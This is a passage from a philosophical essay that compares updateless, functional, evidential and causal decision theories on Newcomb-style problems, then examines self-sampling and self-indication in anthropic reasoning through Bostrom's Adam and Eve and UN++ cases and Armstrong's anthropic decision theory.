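The policy of paying, evaluated before the toss, scores 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so UDT recommends paying. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because you already know that the coin landed tails, and paying neither causes the prize nor gives you any evidence that you will get it. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for paying to have the higher score. If he is right with probability a about both payers and refusers, paying scores 5,000a − 50 and refusing scores 5,000(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above 50.5%.

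cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, explains that the agent never shifts any weight to the world she finds herself in. The heads world and the tails world each keep half, and her decision has consequences in both. AlephNeil traces this to a view of the world on which all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel universes, and on which there is no difference in principle between an agent and an automaton that works the same way. Someone who holds that view can regard the $100 as a price she pays for a gain elsewhere. If only one outcome ever occurs, nobody gets the $10,000, and the case for paying has to rest on the merits of the policy.

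A case called Parfit's hitchhiker shows those merits more clearly. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once there. In AlephNeil's numbers, being left behind is worth 0, reaching town is worth 10, and paying costs 1. Once you are in town, you do better by 1 if you keep the money. But if the driver's predictions are always right, people who would keep it never reach town. If he is right with probability a, the policy of paying scores 9a and the policy of not paying scores 10(1 − a), so paying is better if a is above about 53%.

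William MacAskill objects to theories of this kind by appealing to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which you should take the best option when you know exactly what each one will give you. You have this knowledge both in town and after the coin lands tails. Nearly everybody agrees that it is good to be disposed to pay, and that a causal agent in the desert would bind herself to pay if she could. But the two sides give different advice to a person who reaches town without having bound herself and has to decide whether to hand over the money. Their dispute is therefore more than a verbal one about whether to call the payment rational or to say that it follows from a rational disposition.

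One reply is that an agent doesn't need to bind herself if she would already act as she would have bound herself to act. CDT can't fully give an agent this ability, even if she can rewrite herself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can predict a wealthy trading program from its code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying. A program that follows CDT would make itself refuse, and so avoid the threat, only if it foresaw this before he obtained its code.

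But if he already has the original code, his forecast doesn't depend causally on anything the program now does to itself. The program expects that changing itself won't affect whether he releases the virus, so it remains willing to pay. Under UDT, it would reason that the researcher's copy of the code also makes this decision about whether to change. If the program decides to refuse, the copy will too, and the researcher will find that out.

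### Boxes the agent can see into

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if he predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. When she sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking the $1,000 in the other box as well, because she is now certain of the contents whichever choice she makes.

MacDermott and colleagues compare the results for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. An agent who always takes both boxes averages

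0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent who takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty averages

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

UDT and FDT recommend the second policy. If the predictor never errs, an agent's policy of taking both boxes on seeing the million ensures that she never sees it.

Followers of UDT and FDT conclude that when the agent looks at the million and considers taking both boxes, she should picture an empty box, which sounds absurd because she can see that it is full. They argue that the problem includes a claim about her own choice that she seems able to falsify. Suppose someone offers you a biscuit or a blow to the head and adds, truthfully, that you are going to choose the blow. Before you can evaluate the biscuit, you need to know what would happen if you made his statement false, and you might not get a biscuit. Under the rules of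 the transparent game, people who would take both boxes find the second one empty.

Real predictors make mistakes, so someone could take both boxes even when the predictor has filled the opaque one. A defender can answer this by splitting the predictor's 99% accuracy into two cases. He reasons flawlessly about the chooser with probability 98%, and guesses by tossing a coin with probability 2%. If he guesses, she should take both boxes. If he reasons flawlessly, taking both boxes when the opaque one is full is as impossible as defecting against a twin who cooperates, and taking one box is better by $999,000. The flawless case has far more weight, so she should take one box.

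This argument uses the agent's weights from before she looked. A critic can reply that an agent who sees the million and takes both boxes has thereby shown that the predictor was guessing, so both boxes are better. The defender will say that she has no control over whether he guessed. Both replies are consistent, so the split into cases works only for someone who already keeps the earlier weights. It therefore gives no independent reason to ignore the observation.

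The advice is harder to accept when the agent sees that the box is empty. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if he predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing it empty. An agent who would leave the $1,000 if the box is empty, and take both boxes if it is full, averages 0.99 × 1,001,000 = $990,990. An agent who always takes both averages $11,000. UDT recommends the first policy, so about one in a hundred agents who follow it will see an empty box, leave the $1,000 and get nothing.

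The game makes sense only if the predictor forecasts the agent's policy. If he tries to forecast what she will actually take, she can make his forecast wrong by taking just the one box if it is empty and both if it is full. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by requiring that accurate predictions depend on the agent's decision rule and not on the decision itself. A prediction about how she would respond to a full box meets this requirement, and every policy then has a consistent result.

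### Conditioning on acts and on policies

An evidential theorist can also evaluate policies. Ordinary EDT conditions on the act and everything the agent has observed, while updateless EDT conditions on her policy and ignores her observations. MacDermott and colleagues make the same distinction for causal and functional theories, which gives six rules in total.

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
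|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's policy was in place before the forecast and helped to cause it. It still defects against the twin because the agent's policy doesn't cause the twin's, even though both come from the same source code. Choosing a policy isn't enough by itself to make the agent take only one box when the boxes are transparent. If she still conditions on seeing the million, her best policy is to take both.

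A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein shows how the two evidential rules differ. An investor has a 0.4% credence that a scandal will cost her $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and predicts her perfectly. The researcher sends her a letter asking for $100 million in just two situations: there is no scandal and she will pay, or there is a scandal and she won't. The letter explains all of this.

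Once she has the letter, EDT tells her to pay. Paying implies that there is no scandal, so it costs $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal that costs $150 million. But if she conditions on her policy before any letter arrives, the expected losses are

Pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million

Refuse: 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million

Her policy gives no evidence about whether there is a scandal. It affects only whether she usually gets a letter and what news the letter brings. Updateless EDT therefore refuses to pay, which avoids one of the most damaging results for EDT without appealing to causes.

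MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only credences, and they say it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that may not be well defined, such as the one in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. If the policy of smoking is evidence of the gene, conditioning on that policy still favours abstaining. Some evidential theorists reply that the gene must work through something like a craving, so once the smoker notices the craving, giving in to it is no further evidence of the gene. Yudkowsky points out that supporters of this "tickle defence" believe it also leads to taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

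UDT has trouble with the smoking case too. AlephNeil says that the gene has in effect written part of the agent's code before she can control it, and that UDT ignores this correlation. One reader of his post thought this was like cheating. A better defence is that the statistics come from people who choose in other ways. If everyone who follows a theory smokes, with or without the gene, then smoking is no evidence of the gene among its followers. The problem as stated can't arise for someone who knows this about herself. The case is therefore a poor test of UDT, but the same defence works equally well for an evidential agent who knows how her own theory works.

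### If a fixed computation had another output

A deterministic procedure with given inputs can have only one output, so asking what would happen if it had another is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337. Procedure-based theories need an answer to that question for every option the agent won't take. Conditioning doesn't provide one, because a fully informed agent gives those options zero credence. The theories would have to give weight to impossible worlds, as some of the proposals about determinism do.

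The graph is supposed to show what varies with the procedure, but Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody knows how to draw it from a detailed physical description of the world. A method for drawing it would have to identify a copy of the procedure written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It would also have to draw the right arrows for an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and for one who has only a rough idea of how the agent thinks.

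MacDermott and colleagues add that no experiment could supply the missing information. To learn what CDT needs, a researcher can randomly assign acts to people who face the same choice and record the results. For updateless CDT, she can randomly assign policies. But no one can say, even in principle, how to make a computation give a different output everywhere it runs and observe what changes. This is a serious gap, though an agent doesn't need a general theory to know that an exact copy of herself will do as she does.

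Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of UDT that uses proofs instead of the graph. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some policy leads to each, and follows the first policy for which it finds one. In the blackmail case with the virus, it can prove that if the program refuses, there will be no blackmail, because the researcher's copy refuses too.

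This method can go wrong because a false assumption implies everything. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and the outputs high, medium and low are worth 3, 2 and 1. We can prove that the program doesn't output "medium", and therefore that if it did, the result would be 3. The search may then report "medium" as the program's best policy. The method avoids this error when it evaluates its own choice. If it proved that it would not choose a policy, it would also have a proof that the policy leads to the best result, and so would choose it. That would contradict what it had proved, so if the mathematics is consistent, it never finds such a proof. Soares and Fallenstein still regard the mistake about the simple program as a sign that implication is the wrong way to understand these counterfactuals.

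Greater computing power can also be a handicap. In a game from Vladimir Slepnev, two players write down whole numbers from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A person playing against a powerful UDT agent reasons that it will predict whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

A similar problem affects Newcomb's game if the agent can simulate the predictor. In a 2023 reply to cousin_it's list of open problems, Wei Dai explained that the predictor can expect the agent to work out its forecast, treat it as settled, and take both boxes, so it should leave the second box empty. Under UDT, the agent ignores her observations but not her calculations. The obvious remedy is for her to ignore her calculations too, but Dai said that nobody knew how to do this without causing other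 problems.

Dai also considered a group of agents who follow timeless decision theory, except for one who follows CDT. Everyone knows that there is an exception, but not who it is. Suppose 100 agents meet in pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The 99 timeless agents cooperate, since their partner almost certainly reasons as they do, and average 98/99 × 2, or about 1.98. The CDT agent defects and always gets 3, so he has good reason to avoid becoming more like the others. Dai asks how we can know that we aren't in his position. This undermines the claim that everyone would do better by adopting a procedure-based theory, though it doesn't show that any of the 99 chooses badly.

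### Which prior supplies the weights

Under UDT, an agent keeps her prior weights, but the theory doesn't specify what they should be. In counterfactual mugging, the fairness of the coin seems to determine them. If h is the prior weight of heads, paying has an expected value of 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive when h is more than about 1%.

The coin can be replaced with a fact of arithmetic. The predictor asks you for $100 if the billionth decimal digit of √2 is odd, and pays you $10,000 if it is even and you would have paid had it been odd. You haven't calculated the digit, so you might give each possibility a weight of 1/2. He then shows you that it is odd. You should pay if your prior reflects your earlier ignorance, but refuse if it already includes all the truths of arithmetic, because an even digit then has no weight. Your present knowledge is the same in both cases, so whether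 you should pay depends entirely on how much arithmetic the prior includes.

Using the credences you had at some earlier time doesn't solve this. There may never have been a time when you knew about the predictor's offer but not about the digit. Going back far enough to undo everything you have learned since would also restore your childhood errors, and few people would want a policy chosen using those. So the prior may have to represent a state of mind that nobody has ever been in.

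Some versions of UDT use the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program could generate. In the discussion below cousin_it's post, Vladimir Nesov called this wrong for most preferences, including human ones, while cousin_it answered that UDT can work with any prior. Another participant noticed that people give heads and tails equal weight because they see no reason to expect either Solomonoff weight to be higher, not because they have calculated the weights, which isn't possible in practice. They are relying on their present uncertainty about the prior, although the theory requires them to use the prior itself.

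Ordinary EDT and CDT don't need this extra ingredient. EDT uses only the agent's current credences, and CDT adds causal information. One could therefore treat the theories as answers to separate questions, with UDT identifying the best policy and the others the best act once the agent has made an observation. An updateless theorist can object that one person's choices should not work against each other. The traveller in the desert wants her later self to pay, because a good predictor will leave her there if her later self would refuse. That is a strong reason to follow a policy when the earlier self existed and had the same aims. In the √2 case, there may never have been an earlier self who wanted you to pay, and the strength of the reason for paying depends on how good the prior is.

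## Choices that change how many observers exist

Unlike an updateless agent, most agents change their weights as they learn, and they can learn their place among all the people who ever live. On one view of how to use that knowledge, a plan about future population can be evidence about a random event that has already happened.

Suppose a couple know that they are the first two humans, and they plan to have billions of descendants unless some improbable event has occurred. If it hasn't, they are the first two people out of billions, which looks like a remarkable coincidence. If it has, only two people will ever live, and their position is unremarkable. Making the plan therefore seems to give them a strong reason to believe that the event occurred.

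### Two sampling assumptions

This reasoning depends on the self-sampling assumption. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, states it as the rule that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the group with which an agent compares herself, and he takes it to include every intelligent observer who ever lives. If N is the total number of observers and R is her position in the order of birth, then for every position r from 1 to n,

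C(R = r | N = n) = 1/n

Under the self-indication assumption, your own existence is evidence that there are many observers, so you multiply each world's weight by the number of observers in it.

The two rules are easier to compare in a common form. Let C(w) be the agent's credence in a world w before she takes her own existence and position into account. Let n(w) be the number of observers in w, and m(w) the number of them who could be her, given everything she knows about herself. Her credence in w is then proportional to

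Self-sampling: C(w) · m(w)/n(w)

Self-indication: C(w) · m(w)

Self-sampling and self-indication give different answers in Bostrom's incubator case. A machine creates one observer in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more observers in cells 2 to 100. An observer who doesn't know her cell number should be 50% confident of heads by self-sampling and about 99% confident by self-indication. If she then learns that she is in cell 1, her confidence in heads should fall to about 1% by self-sampling and to 50% by self-indication.

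The best-known use of self-sampling is the doomsday argument. Someone starts 5% confident that there will be 200 billion humans in total and 95% confident that there will be 200 trillion. She then considers that about 60 billion people were born before her. That place in the birth order is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so her credence in the smaller total rises to 98%.

Self-indication cancels this shift. Ken Olum defends it in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, arguing that we should treat possible observers in the same way as actual ones, which makes us more likely to exist at all if our species is long-lived. But self-indication also has strange results. Bostrom imagines physicists with two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them to cancel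 the experiment that would decide between the theories because, by self-indication, the one with more observers is about a trillion times more likely to be true. In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) reject Olum's defence and argue that one can consistently reject both self-indication and the doomsday argument.

### Eve's card trick

In one of Bostrom's stories, Adam shuffles a deck of cards in the morning. Later, Eve, who has had no contact with the cards, decides to make it the case that the shuffle left the queen of spades on top. She and Adam resolve to have a child unless that card is on top. They know that if they have a child, they will be expelled from Eden and, say, 10 billion people will live in all, and that otherwise nobody else will ever live.

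| | Queen of spades on top | Another card on top |
|---|---|---|
| Prior credence | 1/52 | 51/52 |
| Number of observers | 2 | 10 billion |
| Observers who could be Eve | 1 | 1 |
| Weight by self-sampling, before scaling | 1/52 × 1/2 | 51/52 × 1/(10 billion) |
| Weight by self-indication | 1/52 | 51/52 |

Self-sampling gives odds of about 98 million to one that the queen is on top, while self-indication leaves her credence at 1/52. If the couple had made no such plan, the number of people would not depend on the card, and both rules would give 1/52.

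The result depends heavily on how reliable the plan is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the couple would fail to have a child even if another card were on top. That possibility also leaves only two people in the world, so self-sampling raises its probability, and Eve's credence in the queen falls to about 66%. If the chance of failure is 10%, her credence falls to about 16%. She should therefore take seriously anything that could make her plan fail, just as Effingham's marksman should expect an accident.

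Observers other than Eve's descendants also affect the result. If a trillion observers live elsewhere whatever Eve does, her descendants would hardly change the total, and under self-sampling her credence in the queen rises only from 1.92% to 1.94%. Bostrom accepts that the doomsday argument fails for a similar reason if there are many extraterrestrial civilisations. It is odd that Eve's confidence about a deck of cards should depend so much on whether there is life on distant planets.

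### Evidence without influence

Bostrom denies that Eve's resolution affects the deck, although it looks like backward causation. He compares the resolution to a falling barometer, which indicates rain without causing it. He works out the details for a companion case, in which Adam resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past his cave, and suggests that the card trick works similarly.

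Someone outside the reference class who knew the same facts about the world would give the deer's appearance its ordinary probability. Bostrom works out what would have happened if Adam had made the plan by looking at the closest world in which Adam makes it, with the same laws and the same history up to that point. The deer in that world are where they actually were, so none comes. Likewise, if Eve had made her resolution, the top card would have been whichever one Adam's shuffle had already put there.

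We know that billions of people came after the first two, so such plans would almost certainly have failed. Bostrom thinks that because Adam and Eve don't know this, it would be rational for them to expect success, although they would be mistaken. He adds that any method of probabilistic reasoning misleads some people in unusual positions, and the position of the first two humans is extremely unusual.

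The practical advice remains despite this explanation. Suppose Eve assigns a utility of 100 to having the queen on top and −50 to expulsion from Eden, and cares about nothing else. Let p be her credence that the queen is on top when she applies CDT.

| Theory and assumption | Make the resolution | Don't make it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with self-sampling | about 100 | 1.9 |
| EDT with self-indication | −47.1 | 1.9 |
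| CDT with either | 100p − 50(1 − p) | 100p |

A causal decision theorist can accept self-sampling and still advise Eve against making the resolution, since it can only add a risk of expulsion. But an evidential decision theorist has no reason to change her advice on learning that the resolution is only evidence and not a cause, because the theorist never claimed that taking one box in Newcomb's problem causes the million to be there.

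The evidential theorist has less support here than in Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box usually find the million. Across many separate worlds in which a couple makes Eve's resolution, only about one couple in 52 would find the queen on top. An evidential theorist who dislikes the advice can therefore attribute it to self-sampling and keep her decision theory.

The comparison with a barometer is also imperfect, because a needle pushed down by hand no longer indicates rain. But Eve's resolution is still evidence when she makes it freely, or even when a coin toss decides whether she makes it. Price counts an act as a cause when it remains evidence from the point of view of the person deciding. On his account, self-sampling would imply that Eve causes the queen to have been on top. Anyone who finds that absurd must reject either his account or self-sampling.

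### A world government and the gamma-ray bursts

Nobody alive can be in Adam and Eve's position, so Bostrom adds a case that people might one day be able to carry out. In 2100, an all-powerful and extremely stable world government called UN++ learns that several dangerous gamma-ray bursts each have a 90% chance of striking soon. It resolves that for each burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some large factor.

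This plan can also concern the past, because gamma rays travel at the speed of light. If the source is 1,000 light years away, a burst that arrives next year happened 999 years ago.

For a single burst and a factor of 1,000, self-sampling gives the burst a weight of 0.9/1,000 = 0.0009 and no burst a weight of 0.1, so the government's credence in the burst falls from 90% to about 0.9%. With ten possible bursts, the ordinary probability that none will happen is one in ten billion, but the plan raises the government's credence in that outcome to about 91%.

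Suppose a burst reduces value by 100 units and the colonies reduce it by 5. Under EDT with self-sampling, adopting the plan for one burst has a value of about −0.9, and not adopting it has a value of −90. Under CDT, adopting the plan is worse than not adopting it by 5b, where b is the government's credence in the burst. Bostrom agrees that, under CDT, the government should reject the plan if the plan has no causal influence.

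He also considers a theory of causation on which a long enough run of such coincidences would count as causal influence. The government's choice would then be evidence about whether it has this power. As in the armour case, the option it expects to take looks better. If it expects to adopt the plan, it should think it probably has the power, and so should adopt it. If it expects not to, it should think it lacks the power, and so should not.

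Bostrom argues that people's ability to create such a government doesn't imply that they have the power to stop distant explosions, even if the bursts would probably fail to happen once they created it. If nobody adopts the plan, it can still be false that adopting it would have stopped the bursts.

Self-sampling also makes it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever carry out the plan. If a government did, either the bursts would mysteriously fail to happen or we would be among the very first of an enormous number of humans, and both are extremely improbable. Such a government would also find it hard to be certain that it would always keep to the plan, or that no aliens live in some remote part of the universe. Milan Ćirković has suggested that doubts about whether all the conditions hold make such cases less troubling. Bostrom replies in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* that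 more realistic versions would shift credence less, but would still shift it. He finds the remaining results "sufficiently repugnant" to look for a more general theory, in which the reference class can vary. An agent could then avoid the shift by leaving the possible descendants out of her class, but she would need a reason other than disliking the result.

John Leslie, who accepts the doomsday argument, resists this kind of result in another way. He thinks self-sampling works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is determined or nearly so, and he therefore denies that it can reassure Eve about an ordinary risk of pregnancy. Bostrom denies that determinism matters. Even if Leslie is right, his restriction would do little to avoid the result in the card trick, because the order of the deck and the couple's firm resolution already determine whether they will have a child.

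A further difficulty is that if the queen had a 1/52 chance of coming out on top, the Principal Principle seems to require a credence of 1/52 that it did. Bostrom answers a similar problem by treating knowledge of one's own position among humans as inadmissible evidence, like an oracle's report. But an oracle's report is informative because the event she describes causes it. Eve is one of the first two humans whichever card is on top, so it is harder to see why her position should override the chance.

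### Anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory drops the question of how confident Eve should be and asks only what she should do. It gives worlds their ordinary prior weights, without adjusting them for the number of observers or for the agent's own position. It then scores an option by

U(A) = Σ_w C(w) · V(w, A)

where V(w, A) is the value of w if the agent and everyone whose decision is linked to hers choose A. The approach resembles updateless choice, but concentrates on how agents count one another's decisions and interests.

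A link is a restriction on the decisions that two agents can reach together. The theory uses only self-confirming links, which hold if both agents believe them. For example, two identical agents who share a belief about their choices reason in the same way and choose alike, so the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming and the belief that they will choose differently is false.

Suppose a fair coin determines whether there will be one copy of an agent, on heads, or two, on tails. Each copy can pay x for a coupon that returns $1 on tails. The copies are identical, so they all buy or all refuse. An agent who adds up the gains of every copy values buying at

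½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x

and will pay up to about 67 cents. An agent who cares about the average gain per copy values it at

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and will pay up to 50 cents. Total values therefore lead to the price that self-indication seems to recommend, and average values to the price that self-sampling seems to recommend, although both agents give heads and tails a weight of 1/2. A selfish agent's price depends on how she identifies herself. It is 50 cents if she counts whoever exists after heads as herself, and 67 cents if she thinks that person might have been someone else.

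An agent's credences therefore can't be inferred from prices alone. *Anthropics* argues that self-indication must be paired with a causal-like decision theory to give the best results as judged in advance, while self-sampling with the smallest reference class (only observers in the agent's exact situation) must be paired with an evidential-like one. The coupon example shows why, for an agent who values both copies' gains equally.

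| Credence in tails | Purchases she counts | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, by self-indication | Only her own | 67 cents |
| 1/2, by self-sampling | Every copy's | 67 cents |
| 2/3, by self-indication | Every copy's | 80 cents |

The 80-cent price counts the extra copy twice, once in the credence and once in the value of the outcome. If every copy pays 75 cents, then before the toss they can expect to lose 12.5 cents in total. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* finds no principled objection to acting on both factors. It grants that an agent might want to commit to refusing such bets before she has evidence about her own position, but argues that beliefs about that position may rest on basic epistemic principles, whether or not they lead to profitable bets.

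### Eve with total, average and selfish values

If Eve is selfish and already knows who she is, her choice is not linked to those of her possible descendants. Anthropic decision theory then gives the queen a weight of 1/52 and scores the resolution at −47.1, as EDT does with self-indication.

Armstrong notes that selfish people could act as self-sampling recommends if everyone started life fully rational but ignorant of who they were, and could make binding commitments then. To such a person, a ticket that pays the first two humans if the queen is on top would be worth about 98 million times as much as one that pays them if it isn't, because in a crowded world she would almost certainly be someone else. If she bound herself to trade at that rate and then discovered that she was Eve, she would act as if she were nearly certain of the queen. Without the commitment, she would go back to the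 ordinary odds. The real Eve never went through this stage, so, as with the bet on a digit of √2, it is unclear why she should follow a policy that nobody chose.

Average values can also explain why the government adopts the plan. In Armstrong's treatment of the world government, creating more people lowers the average harm from a burst. If the harm averages 100 per person, and the additional people live as well as the others would without a burst, increasing the population a thousandfold reduces the average harm to 0.1. The government therefore adopts the plan even though it still expects a burst with 90% probability. Under total values, adding people doesn't reduce the harm, so the plan makes sense only if the extra lives are worth creating for their own sake.

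However, average values don't always reproduce the advice of self-sampling when a choice changes the population. Suppose the lives of Adam and Eve are each worth 100 if the queen is on top and 0 if it isn't, and each descendant's life is worth d. Ignoring the couple's tiny share of the large population, the average is

Resolution: 1/52 × 100 + 51/52 × d

No resolution: 1/52 × 100

If d is 100, the resolution scores 100, as it would if Eve were sure of the queen. If d is 0, the options tie. If the descendants "cover the Earth with misery", as in Bostrom's story, she should not make the resolution. If Eve cares only about her own life, EDT with self-sampling recommends the resolution in all three cases.

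The difference arises because self-sampling divides a world's weight by its population, and EDT scales the weights up to sum to 1 under each option. Averaging divides a world's value by its population but doesn't scale the result. In the coupon case the scaling is the same for both options, so it makes no difference, but Eve's resolution changes the population and therefore the scaling. If Eve makes the resolution because she trusts self-sampling, she expects the top card to be the queen, whereas if she makes it because of average values, she expects some other card and thinks the resolution is worthwhile because of how well her descendants will live.

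Many people will find it as strange to create billions of people to dilute a harm as to expect the harm not to happen. Armstrong attributes the strangeness to average values, which is fair, but this doesn't answer someone who rejects those values and wants to know which card is on top. His theory also needs an agreed way to divide the gains when linked agents are not identical, and he doesn't supply one. Causal theorists may reject the links altogether, as they do when two programs with the same code each decide whether to cooperate.
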